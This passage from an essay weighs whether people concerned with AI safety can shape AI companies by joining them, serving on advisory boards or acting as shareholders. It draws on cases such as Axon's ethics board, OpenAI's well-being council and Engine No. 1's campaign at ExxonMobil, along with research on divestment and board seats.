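A company can end up with staff who think alike without changing anyone's mind. Candidates choose employers they already partly agree with. Carlsmith, for example, was more comfortable with Anthropic than with some of its competitors because its values were closer to his own. Those who disagree most also tend to leave, as many of OpenAI's safety staff did in 2024 and Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic in 2026. The remaining staff may therefore be calmer than people outside because their less calm colleagues left, even if the company changed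 nobody's views.

There is plenty of evidence from AI companies for this kind of sorting but very little for conversion. To measure conversion, researchers would have to survey people before they joined and again a year or two later, and compare them with people who turned down similar offers. Nobody seems to have published such a survey. It would be cheap, and the companies' safety staff might be willing to take part.

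Equity gives employees a reason to see the company's success as good news. Carlsmith points out that this matters most for people with influence over safety decisions, because they can affect the trade-off between caution and the value of their own shares. The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave while a sale of their shares was at stake. But they had other motives too, so the episode can't show how much the money mattered.

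Laboratory evidence makes an effect plausible. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident. They asked each person to predict the judge's award, then had each pair negotiate a settlement. When people learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side had changed how they read the evidence, even though they were paid for accurate predictions. This is the best support for Elmore's claim that people change without noticing, and the 1995 participants had only spent minutes in an assigned role, whereas people who join a company may spend years there and hold a large block of its shares.

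Money can also have this effect on people outside the companies. When a reader asked about private investors, Elmore said that owning shares in an AI company was hazardous too, because it tied "their 'success' to yours". Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith held shares in listed companies that stood to gain from AI.

Friendship probably matters at least as much. Selznick remarked that people often feel brave when they defy distant enemies while their friends warmly approve. He added, in a passage that Betz quotes, that "conformity is relative to the specific social environment of the individual". An Anthropic researcher who warns publicly about extinction may be saying what their colleagues all believe. A campaigner who denounces Anthropic at a meeting of campaigners may be doing the same, so Selznick's remark is no reason to trust outsiders more.

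The evidence on friendship in AI is personal testimony from two people, neither of whom had a way to check their impressions. The LessWrong critic blamed affiliation with OpenAI for low integrity among safety researchers, including the critic. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, replied to Elmore that her picture of inevitable corruption did not match his impression of the people he knew. He also thought that people who wanted jobs in AI policy felt more pressure to watch their words than people who dealt with the companies.

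Selznick also studied this problem from the side of a group that sends its members into other organisations, the Communist Party. Betz explains that these members might come to put the other organisations' interests ahead of the party's. The party tried to prevent this by cutting members off from outside friends and filling their time with party work. This protected their convictions, but a group that shuts itself off completely cannot influence anyone. AI safety groups face a mild version of the same choice when they decide how much contact to keep with friends who have joined the companies.

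Habit changes people's thinking more slowly. Selznick described how everyday decisions create precedents, alliances and loyalties, until members value an organisation for itself rather than as a tool. Many people joined Anthropic because they saw it as a means to safer AI. If they came to value the company for its own sake, they would find it hard to agree that it should close, even if closing were the safest course.

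Anthropic's commitments have changed over the years. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors believed the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It now does, though he thinks its early reluctance was genuine and that it took costly steps to hold back. Critics have also accused it of quietly weakening its safety policy, for example by narrowing a requirement to protect models from theft so that it excluded theft by employees with access to them. Carlsmith had not examined that change in detail but thought it might have been reasonable.

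Someone who joined Anthropic for its early restraint and is still there has accepted much that they might once have refused. They may have been right to do so, if restraint by one company turned out to achieve little. Anthropic's changes in position are on record, but we can only guess whether its staff lowered their standards too.

### Precautions

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that it might be an echo chamber and that people are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning that they absorb the beliefs around them. He had heard complaints about groupthink there, and about too much confidence that the company would put safety before profit. He planned to judge these complaints for himself once inside.

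As precautions, he had published his main views on AI before joining, and he meant to stay in touch with people who held different ones. He intended to live so that he could comfortably leave, or see his Anthropic shares lose their value. If he could not write as much as he wanted in public, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. But he declined to promise that his views would not move towards those of his colleagues, because he might learn something.

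A reader called Jason suggested further safeguards in reply to Elmore. New employees could live on much less than their salary and save most of the rest, keep friends with no ties to the company, and look for an objective way to check whether their views were drifting. They could also announce in advance which events would make them reconsider the job and which would make them quit. Carlsmith's plans include the financial safeguard and some of the outside contact. He named no specific act by Anthropic that would make him resign, although he said the company might one day need to drop out of the race.

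If Elmore is right that people do not notice the change, then a promise to watch oneself offers very little protection. Better precautions work even after a person's judgement has shifted. Savings make it possible to quit regardless of what one believes. If someone publicly commits to quitting over a particular event, other people can point out that it has happened. Carlsmith's published views are useful for the same reason, since anyone can compare what he wrote in 2025 with what he writes in 2027.

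When Carlsmith announced his move, Elmore replied on X with one word, "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. Speaking to Shapira on the podcast *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she extended the charge to him and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, two prominent writers on AI risk who do not work for an AI company. This is consistent with her view that the companies influence far more people than they employ, but it also makes the claim that joining corrupts people hard to test. If people who never joined can be corrupted in the same way, then joining does not explain it, and one would need to show that employees are affected more.

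### Staff who still say it is dangerous

The best-known counterexample is Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc stresses that Hubinger said this under his own name, while still employed at Anthropic and responsible for the work.

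Hubinger's statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that joining makes people forget the danger or keeps them quiet about it. He has spent years among colleagues with large shareholdings, and he still estimates the risk as higher than many outsiders do. But he is only one case, and a senior researcher whom Anthropic would not want to lose. A junior employee might reasonably expect less tolerance for such a statement.

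But his words were less damaging to Anthropic than they would be to most companies, because Anthropic has always said that AI could be catastrophic. Its distinctive belief is that a careful company should build dangerous AI before a careless one does. Coxon thought this belief kept its staff racing. Hubinger wrote in the same post that Anthropic "is trying its best". If the company changes how its staff think, they would probably come to accept the case for racing, while their estimates of the risk could stay as high as ever.

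Agreement on this point doesn't prove influence either, since many people, including Carlsmith in a qualified form, accepted the argument before they applied for the job. Stronger evidence of independence would be an employee publicly supporting a measure that the company was fighting, or saying that it should stop a profitable project. Christiano came close when he said that AI developers should for now stop improving their training algorithms, but he is a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, not an employee. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang publicly asked OpenAI to accept more outside scrutiny only after it had dismissed them.

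## What have company advisory boards achieved?

Outside advisers keep their own jobs and usually hold no equity, so they avoid some of the pressures that may change an employee's mind. But the company can advertise their names whether or not it listens to them, so advisory boards are a good place to look for harm from lending a company legitimacy. The best-documented boards dealt with patient records, police equipment and erotic chatbots rather than loss of control, so they provide only indirect evidence about frontier AI safety.

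### Two panels at Google

In July 2016, DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, announced a panel of independent reviewers for its health business. That spring, the press had reported that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, was giving DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients for an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. The unpaid reviewers included Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, and Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*. They could examine the business, pay outside experts from a small budget and publish an annual report.

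The panel used these powers. For its 2017 report it hired a security firm to test DeepMind's systems, and it criticised the original agreement with the hospital as unclear. That same week the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, a finding that, unlike the panel's, had legal force. In 2018 the panel asked DeepMind to explain its business model and its relationship with its parent company, and warned that DeepMind could gain too much power over hospitals. Five months later Google announced that it would take over the team behind the app, and the panel came to an end. DeepMind had earlier promised never to connect patients' data to Google accounts or products. It said that hospitals would still control the data, but the panel could no longer check this.

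Google's council did not last long enough to give any advice. On 26 March 2019 the company named eight outsiders to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. They were to meet four times that year to discuss issues such as facial recognition, but had no power to make decisions. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove a member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. On 30 March Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, declined his place, saying that the council was not the right forum for him. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

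The petition probably mattered more than Acquisti's refusal, because Google needed its staff and could have replaced one professor. The episode also shows that a company cannot count on an advisory board to improve its reputation, since this one made Google look worse within a week.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun and most of the body cameras that American police wear, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. According to Police Magazine, the board was to give expert guidance, particularly on how AI affects communities, and its members came from computer science, law enforcement, civil liberties and public policy. That April, as soon as the board was set up, the privacy group EPIC (2018) and a coalition of civil rights organisations urged it to keep real-time facial recognition off Axon's cameras.

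In June 2019 the board published a 42-page report against using face recognition, and Axon agreed to hold off for the time being, according to the public radio station BTPM (2019). The board concluded that the technology was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with Axon's withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media, and with Axon's support for legislation on licence-plate readers. The members were resigning in protest, so they had little reason to flatter the company, but they had some reason to overstate their own influence.

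The resignations were over a drone armed with a Taser. Axon had proposed a small trial in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board spent a year on the proposal, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon Enterprise's Proposal*. It drew up safeguards and commissioned a research review, which found mixed evidence on whether Tasers lead police to use force more often. The Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways* acknowledges that Axon was willing to accept meaningful safeguards. But the majority still worried about deeper problems in policing, and in May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial.

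On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to place armed drones in schools and other public places and use AI surveillance to activate them. Axon had committed to consulting the board but never asked it about such a use, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*. Members learned of the announcement beforehand and pleaded with the company to pull back, but it went ahead. On 6 June nine of the twelve resigned. The chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project the same day and said the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation", according to PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022).

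The members got their way by resigning publicly, a few days after Axon had rejected their private pleas. Smith was under other pressure too, because a plan to put armed drones in schools would have caused an outcry anyway. But Axon had not backed down when its advisory board voted against the trial, and it backed down within hours of most members resigning.

Neither success was permanent. Axon then bought a maker of military drones, according to the full headline of The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on a watch list, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. Smith called the test early field research and said the technology had become much more accurate. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the ethics board,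 wanted to see the evidence.

A delay of more than six years followed the board's advice, though some of that delay had other causes. Several large technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to police during the same period, under pressure from civil liberties groups and a wider debate about race. Axon's product also did not yet work well, so the company gave up little by following the advice.

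### OpenAI's advisers

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, with eight members from fields such as psychology and psychiatry (Digital Watch, *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*). The council advises on how ChatGPT should behave with people in distress and what safeguards teenagers need. OpenAI kept the power to make every decision, writing in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

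OpenAI says individual members of its advisory board had already influenced its parental controls by helping it choose which controls to build first and by making the messages that warn parents about a distressed child sound more caring. These changes could matter a great deal to a family, but they didn't require OpenAI to give anything up.

A question with more money at stake came up within hours of the council's launch, when Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode", and the members unanimously objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says they feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. One adviser warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI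 had already told them it planned to go ahead regardless.

OpenAI postponed the launch of its erotic ChatGPT feature in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The council wanted this result, but so did several more powerful groups. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, staff doubted that the feature served the company's mission, and investors saw a large risk to its reputation for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI's age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, which could have exposed some 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 to the feature.

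Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, called OpenAI's retreat "simply a pure business decision" in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week, which supports this reading. The council's advice may have mattered most after somebody broke confidentiality and leaked it, because investors and the public could then read that OpenAI's chosen experts had unanimously opposed the plan. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

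The council does not appear to have published any advice, so outsiders cannot tell how often OpenAI follows its recommendations. By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed only six members, with no explanation of why the other two were missing. In October the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that safeguards in a version of ChatGPT for teenagers did not work as promised, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. It is not publicly known whether the council had recommended those safeguards or stronger ones.

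OpenAI has other advisory bodies, one of which may have a role in safety. When Tomek Korbak and two colleagues protested against their dismissal in October 2026, they addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, a "Mission Advisory Council" and an internal safety group, and wrote that all three held "oversight responsibility for safety". OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly who sits on the Mission Advisory Council, what it may see or whether anyone must respond to its advice. A council the public doesn't know about gives the company little undue legitimacy, but its members also have no public audience if managers ignore them.

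OpenAI's newest advisory group has a clearer and narrower mandate. In September 2026 the company said that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems. *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes a panel that will guide how the company reviews and communicates such results. OpenAI announced the panel after it had trained the model.

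### Ethics washing

Critics accuse a company of ethics washing when it adopts principles, panels or advisers to look responsible, and especially to avoid binding rules, without changing much of what it does. The accusation concerns the company's motives, but the legitimacy an advisory board provides can do harm even when the company is sincere, because legislators may be persuaded that they need not act.

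The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the accusation of ethics washing from inside an advisory body. He belonged to a group of 52 experts, many of them from industry, who wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. In a 2019 newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he said he had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Other members had the term removed, and the final text described these uses only as critical concerns. The non-binding guidelines did not prevent legislation, however, and the EU's AI Act banned social scoring five years later.

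OpenAI's nonprofit commission is a more direct test of whether advisers reassure officials. In April 2025, while trying to free its business from the nonprofit's control, OpenAI appointed four prominent advisers to the commission, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta. OpenAI needed approval from California's attorney general, and Fortune's *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) pointed out that the commission could strengthen the company's credibility. The commission consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months (OpenAI Nonprofit Commission, 2025). In July, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*, it recommended that a nonprofit keep control because the technology was "too consequential" to leave to a corporation alone.

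So the commission's advice was not what OpenAI had originally wanted. However, the company had already dropped that part of its plan in May after talks with the attorneys general, who went on to impose written conditions in October. If OpenAI had hoped that famous advisers would make the attorneys general less demanding, there is little sign that they did. One of the four advisers, the physician Robert Ross, later joined the well-being council.

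Experiments on environmental policy suggest that companies can weaken support for regulation by reassuring people. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told American voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary efforts to pollute less. Fairly modest efforts reduced support for strict government rules in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when a whole industry took part. By analogy, advisers who lend their legitimacy to a joint body for all frontier developers would weaken support for regulation more than those on one company's panel. But nobody seems to have tested whether an AI company's advisers have this effect.

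### Paying for expertise

Advisers reassure people only if they look independent, and many of the academics who could advise AI companies already take money from them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla studied AI researchers at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from a large technology company. The Abdallas compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research, but did not measure whether the money changed the AI researchers' conclusions.

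Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 39 that found it harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry, and no other feature of the articles, including their quality, explained the conclusion. The industry may have chosen scientists who already agreed with it, in which case its money bought publicity for their opinions rather than changing them. Regulators would have been misled either way. Unlike tobacco companies, AI companies fund many researchers who say publicly that the product is dangerous.

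*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by Bertrand and colleagues, covers American federal rules from 2003 to 2016 and comes closer to showing an effect on government. Soon after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same proposed rules as the company, and in similar language. When both commented, the regulator's discussion of the final rule resembled the company's comments more closely. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if officials give extra weight to a view that seems to have independent support.

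In AI policy, the main evidence is experts' observations. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten described academic capture, where funding or access steers research, and nine described companies' control of information. Seven thought officials defer to the industry because of its status. The experts worried that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others.

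These counts reflect what a small group of experts worries about and don't measure how often each kind of influence succeeds. Still, a company could use an advisory board for several kinds of influence at once, since it chooses the questions, supplies the information and benefits from the advisers' status. Wei and colleagues recommended independent funding for AI policy work and more technical expertise inside government, which would make officials less dependent on experts the companies had chosen.

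### What set Axon's board apart

Defenders of advisory work can reply that it produces information and delay even when the company rejects the advice. The members who resigned from Axon's board said they had had an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were considering building. They shared some of what they learned with legislators and the public, and after leaving they published their full reasons for opposing the drone. Nine outside professors and campaigners could also have condemned the drone, but they could not have revealed the 8–4 vote or the broken commitment to consult, and Axon would not have lost anything when they spoke.

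Axon's board had several advantages that the others lacked. It judged particular products before Axon sold them, and it took votes, so everyone could see when the company had ignored it. It published its advice, and Friedman's institute at New York University gave members a place to publish after they resigned. Civil rights groups were already pressing the company. Above all, most of the members were willing to leave together, so no one could present the departures as one person's grievance.

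DeepMind's reviewers could also publish, and they asked harder questions about the company's structure than Axon's board did, but Google could reorganise the business their panel depended on. OpenAI's well-being council objected unanimously, unlike Axon's board over the drone, but its objection stayed private until the leak. None of the council's members is known to have resigned over the feature. They may have thought they could help teenagers more by staying, and OpenAI did drop it without a resignation.

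The same approach would be harder at a frontier developer. Axon had to announce its drone to sell it, but an AI company can take a comparable risk before release without telling its advisers or anyone else. A mass resignation also works only once. When Axon began the facial recognition test in Edmonton, Friedman had already left the board, and he voiced his objections to a reporter.

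## What does evidence from activist investors show?

Axon's advisers got their way by resigning together, but they had no binding vote on what the company sold. Shareholders do have votes, and activist investors buy shares in order to change a company. They can try to win board seats, press managers from outside, or sell, options similar to joining, campaigning and refusing. Economists have studied thousands of activist investors' campaigns, whereas the record of safety-minded people at AI companies is only a handful of cases.

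### How an activist wins a seat

An activist usually buys a small block of shares and first asks managers privately for a change. If the managers refuse, the activist can nominate candidates for the board and ask the other shareholders to elect them. Most shareholders vote by proxy, meaning they tell somebody else how to cast their votes at the annual meeting, so this kind of election is called a proxy contest. The candidates with the most votes take the seats, so a challenger only has to beat the company candidate with the fewest votes. Many contests never reach a vote because the company offers the activist a seat or two to end the campaign.

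Activist investors rarely own enough shares to decide the outcome themselves. *Governance by Persuasion* (Brav, Jiang and Li, 2022) describes funds that buy "a strict minority block" of a company's shares and then press its managers to change course. These funds need the support of the large asset managers that hold shares on behalf of millions of savers. Proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis, which recommend how to vote, can influence those asset managers.

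### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

The best-known example is the campaign that Engine No. 1, a new investment firm, began at the oil company ExxonMobil in December 2020. The firm's stake was worth about $40 million, or 0.02% of the company. According to a commentary on Nordot, no activist fund had won a contested vote with a stake below 0.1% since at least 2013.

Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon had earned poor returns on years of heavy spending and had no credible plan for a world that burns less oil. It wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2021) that there was "little, if any, chance" that carbon capture would spare the company from transforming its business if the world cut emissions faster. It nominated four people with energy experience for the 12-member board. Exxon called them unqualified but made concessions before the vote, promising $3 billion for projects to lower emissions and adding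 three directors of its own choosing.

At the meeting in May 2021, shareholders elected Gregory Goff, who had run an oil refining company, and Kaisa Hietala, an expert on renewable fuels. ExxonMobil (2021) announced that night that the result for a third nominee, Alexander Karsner, was too close to call and that the fourth had lost. Karsner won a week later, giving the fund's candidates a quarter of the board after what Argus Media called a bruising five-month battle.

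BlackRock held 6.7% of Exxon, and Vanguard and State Street together held 13.9%, according to Morningstar's *Exxon Battle Was About More Than Board Seats* (2021). The three firms' combined stake was about a thousand times Engine No. 1's. *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021), by the law firm Skadden, reports that all three supported at least two of Engine No. 1's candidates, as did several large public pension funds. It calls the vote the first board election truly decided on environmental, social and governance issues. Small individual investors, who usually side with managers, reportedly held 40% of the shares, which makes the result more surprising.

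But these large shareholders had not voted for a smaller oil company. BlackRock thought Exxon's directors knew too little about energy and that its strategy for the energy transition was inadequate, according to *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist* reported that BlackRock supported three of the challengers but also the re-election of the chief executive, Darren Woods, which annoyed environmental groups.

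Exxon expanded its oil and gas business after the new directors joined, disappointing anyone who had hoped they would shrink it. Capital spending rose from about $17 billion in 2021 to more than $25 billion in 2024. In 2023 the company agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Exxon's output of oil and gas grew from the equivalent of about 3.7 million barrels a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024.

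Exxon's record on emissions is more mixed. In January 2022 it set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, and it has since reported lower emissions per barrel. It raised its planned spending on carbon capture, hydrogen and similar projects to as much as $30 billion by 2030, then cut the figure to about $20 billion in December 2025. The 2050 goal excludes emissions from the fuel customers burn, which make up most of the total and rise with sales.

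It is hard to say what the three directors changed. Oil prices jumped when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and without the directors Exxon might have spent more on oil and less on carbon capture. They had also promised better returns, and shareholders did very well. Still, in January 2024, with all three on the board, Exxon sued two investor groups to keep a proposal for faster emission cuts off the ballot. In 2026 its shareholders approved moving its legal home to Texas, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026). Texas lets listed companies refuse proposals from investors who hold neither $1 million of shares nor 3% of the votes.

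A safety-minded outsider who wins a board seat with other people's votes will be expected to serve those people's priorities. Exxon's owners wanted directors who would manage the energy transition profitably. A director who had tried to stop new drilling would probably have failed to persuade the board and then lost the next election.

### What activists achieve on average

A single famous campaign could easily mislead, so large samples are better evidence. Brav, Jiang and Kim estimate that hedge funds press for changes at 200 to 300 listed American companies a year. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008), the standard study of their results, covers more than 1,000 campaigns from 2001 to 2006 and compares what each fund demanded with what it got. Its sample comes largely from the disclosures that American law requires of activists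 who own over 5% of a company.

The activist funds succeeded fully or partly in two-thirds of cases, and most neither sought control nor behaved aggressively. Around the announcement of a campaign, the company's shares rose about 7% more than expected from market movements, and the gain did not reverse over the following year. Afterwards, the companies paid more to shareholders, performed better and replaced their chief executives more often.

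The two-thirds success rate is high, but funds choose companies where they expect to win. They also mostly ask for things that make the other shareholders richer, such as higher dividends or a sale of the business. Delaying a profitable model would cost shareholders money, so the rate is weak evidence of whether a researcher could persuade a frontier developer to do it.

Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015), in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, followed companies for five years after an activist campaign. They found no evidence for critics' claim that activism raises the share price now by depriving the company of investment it needs for the long run, even where the activists had pressed for less investment. This finding is useful to someone who wants an AI company to spend less, because they can argue for restraint without asking shareholders to accept a loss, provided the spending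 is wasteful. They can't make that argument if the spending is dangerous but profitable.

Private talks about social and environmental problems are a closer parallel to what safety-minded people attempt. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015), in *Active ownership*, obtained the confidential records of one large investor committed to responsible investment. The records covered 2,152 sequences of contact with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The investor raised environmental or social issues in 1,252 of these sequences and corporate governance in the other 900. The investor might first draw managers' attention to a problem and later request a specific change. A sequence counted as a success if the company made the change.

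Polite requests from an investor with plenty of shares succeeded in about 18% of cases, on average a year and a half after the first contact, according to a summary of a draft by the CFA Institute (2013). A year and a half is a long time in AI, where Paul Christiano thought full automation of research might be months away.

Shareholders gained when the talks worked. The published version of *Active Ownership*, as quoted in Yeoh (2017), reports that the average company's shares beat comparable ones by 2.3% in the year after the first contact. An earlier draft (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) put the average at 1.8%, with a gain of 4.4% after successful talks and no reaction after failed ones. These results don't prove that the talks caused the gains, because well-managed companies may be both more willing to agree and more likely to prosper.

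The study also found that investors were more likely to succeed at companies that worried about their reputation and could afford to change. On environmental and social issues, success was also more likely when several investors acted together. AI developers fit the first condition fairly well. But the draft also found more success at companies with plenty of cash that spent less on research and equipment, and frontier developers spend heavily on both. Alphabet, for example, spent $91.4 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, up 74% in a year, and $61.1 billion on research and development.

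### What a minority of seats can do

Neither study isolates the effect of the seats, since activists win them at companies already under pressure. A change in German law comes closer to an experiment. German stock corporations have a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers, and the law used to require almost all of them to let workers choose a third of its members. A reform removed this requirement for smaller companies incorporated after August 1994, but those incorporated slightly earlier had to keep their worker directors.

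Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies founded shortly before and after that date. Owners had not decided whether to have worker directors based on the characteristics of their business, so a difference between the two groups is probably due to the board seats. To allow for other differences between older and younger companies, they also examined companies with a legal form that the reform did not affect.

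Worker directors did not raise wages or the share of income that went to workers, even at companies with very flexible pay. But companies with worker directors had long-run capital stocks (such as buildings and machinery) that were 40 to 50 percent larger. Perhaps workers who can see a company's plans trust it more, and owners then find it safer to invest.

If this carries over to AI developers, a minority of directors cannot force the majority to give up something it wants to keep, but may help bring about changes that benefit both. A safety-minded minority might then win better security or more testing, which also protect the business, but fail to win a long delay. The study does not apply to Anthropic's trust, which chooses a majority of the board. Its findings also count somewhat against the hope that adding new kinds of directors will slow a company's growth, although German workers,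 unlike people who fear AI, had good reason to want their employers to expand.

### Why selling shares changes so little

Investors who give up on persuasion can divest, which means selling their shares for reasons of conscience. Divestment might change who votes the shares, but *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2023) points out that this change works against the seller's aim, because the buyer will usually care less about the problem than the seller did. Divestment could also raise the company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand for their money, which would leave the company with fewer projects worth doing.

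The second effect depends on what fraction of wealth divesting investors hold, what fraction of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided stocks move with the rest of the market. A simplified version of the argument has four steps.

1. Investors demand a higher return on shares that add more risk to whatever else they own.
2. Suppose the avoided companies make up a fraction *d* of the market, and divesting investors own a fraction *s* of all wealth. Someone must still own those companies, so everyone else now has *d*/(1 − *s*) of their money in them instead of *d*. The increase is *d* × *s*/(1 − *s*).
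3. Most of this extra holding adds no new risk, because the buyers can hold fewer of the other shares, which rise and fall at much the same time. If the correlation between the two groups is ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the risk is impossible to offset in this way.
4. The market risk premium is the extra return that people demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds. Multiplying by it gives:

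rise in cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × *d* × *s*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − ρ²)

This version assumes that all investors judge risk alike and that both groups of shares are equally volatile. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* puts socially conscious investments at 2% of American stock market wealth in 2021. Suppose investors with 2% of all wealth refuse to own AI companies, those companies make up 20% of the market, the correlation is 0.9 and the premium is 5%. The cost of capital then rises by 5% × 0.2 × 0.0204 × 0.19, or about 0.004 percentage points. A $10 billion data centre would have to earn roughly $400,000 more a year, which would not stop anyone from building it.

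The result barely depends on the exact numbers. If AI shares moved much more independently, with a correlation of 0.5, the rise would still be only 0.015 percentage points. If investors with half of all wealth joined the boycott, it would be 0.19 points. A rise of one full point would require investors with about 84% of all wealth. Berk and van Binsbergen use actual data and also conclude that the effect is too small to matter for companies' investment decisions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they recommend buying shares in the offending companies and using the votes.

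This argument is strong for companies whose shares anyone can buy. It is weaker for a young private company that depends on a few backers, because if one refuses, the company may take months to replace the money. Open Philanthropy's $30 million may have been about a fifth of what OpenAI's nonprofit raised, so its decision whether to give could have mattered more than selling $30 million of Alphabet stock.

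### Why voting can do better

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) conclude that if most investors care even slightly about the harm a company does to others, voting their shares produces the best outcome for society. Selling their shares does so only if all investors care significantly about that harm.

In a hypothetical case, a company could spend $100 million on a safeguard that would spare other people $150 million of harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100, while society would gain $50 million on net. If she gives other people's welfare one ten-thousandth of the weight she gives her own, she values that gain at $5,000, so she votes for the safeguard. Because each shareholder bears so little of the cost, even slight concern for others can outweigh it.

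If she sells, the share price hardly moves, another investor buys the shares, and her portfolio is less balanced. The company will add the safeguard only if so many people sell that its value would otherwise fall by more than $100 million. Each seller makes a real sacrifice but has almost no effect alone, so only people who care a great deal will sell.

Selling shares works better than voting when most investors are purely selfish, because they will defeat any proposal that costs them money, while a minority can still push the share price down somewhat by selling. Even then, neither method generally gives the best result. In an earlier version of the paper, Broccardo and colleagues added that selling can make things worse than if no investor cared about society at all, because an investor's incentive to sell has little to do with what would help society.

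The case for voting depends on several assumptions that are harder to satisfy with AI. Somebody has to put the decision to a vote, managers have to follow the result, and votes have to be proportional to ownership. Shareholders must also roughly agree on the size of the harm, and they clearly disagree about the risk of losing control of AI. If they did believe in that risk, they would hardly need moral reasons to vote for reducing it, since a catastrophe would destroy their savings and perhaps kill them.

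### AI on the ballot

Shareholders of the large technology companies have been voting on AI for several years. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 14a-8 requires American companies, within limits, to put shareholders' proposals on the ballot. Shareholders mostly use these proposals to request reports. Nearly all are advisory, so a board may ignore one even if a majority votes for it.

Support is low and has been falling. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, AI proposals got 21.4% of the vote on average in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Some of the better results, including those that Microsoft (2025) published after its last meeting, were:

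| Company | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
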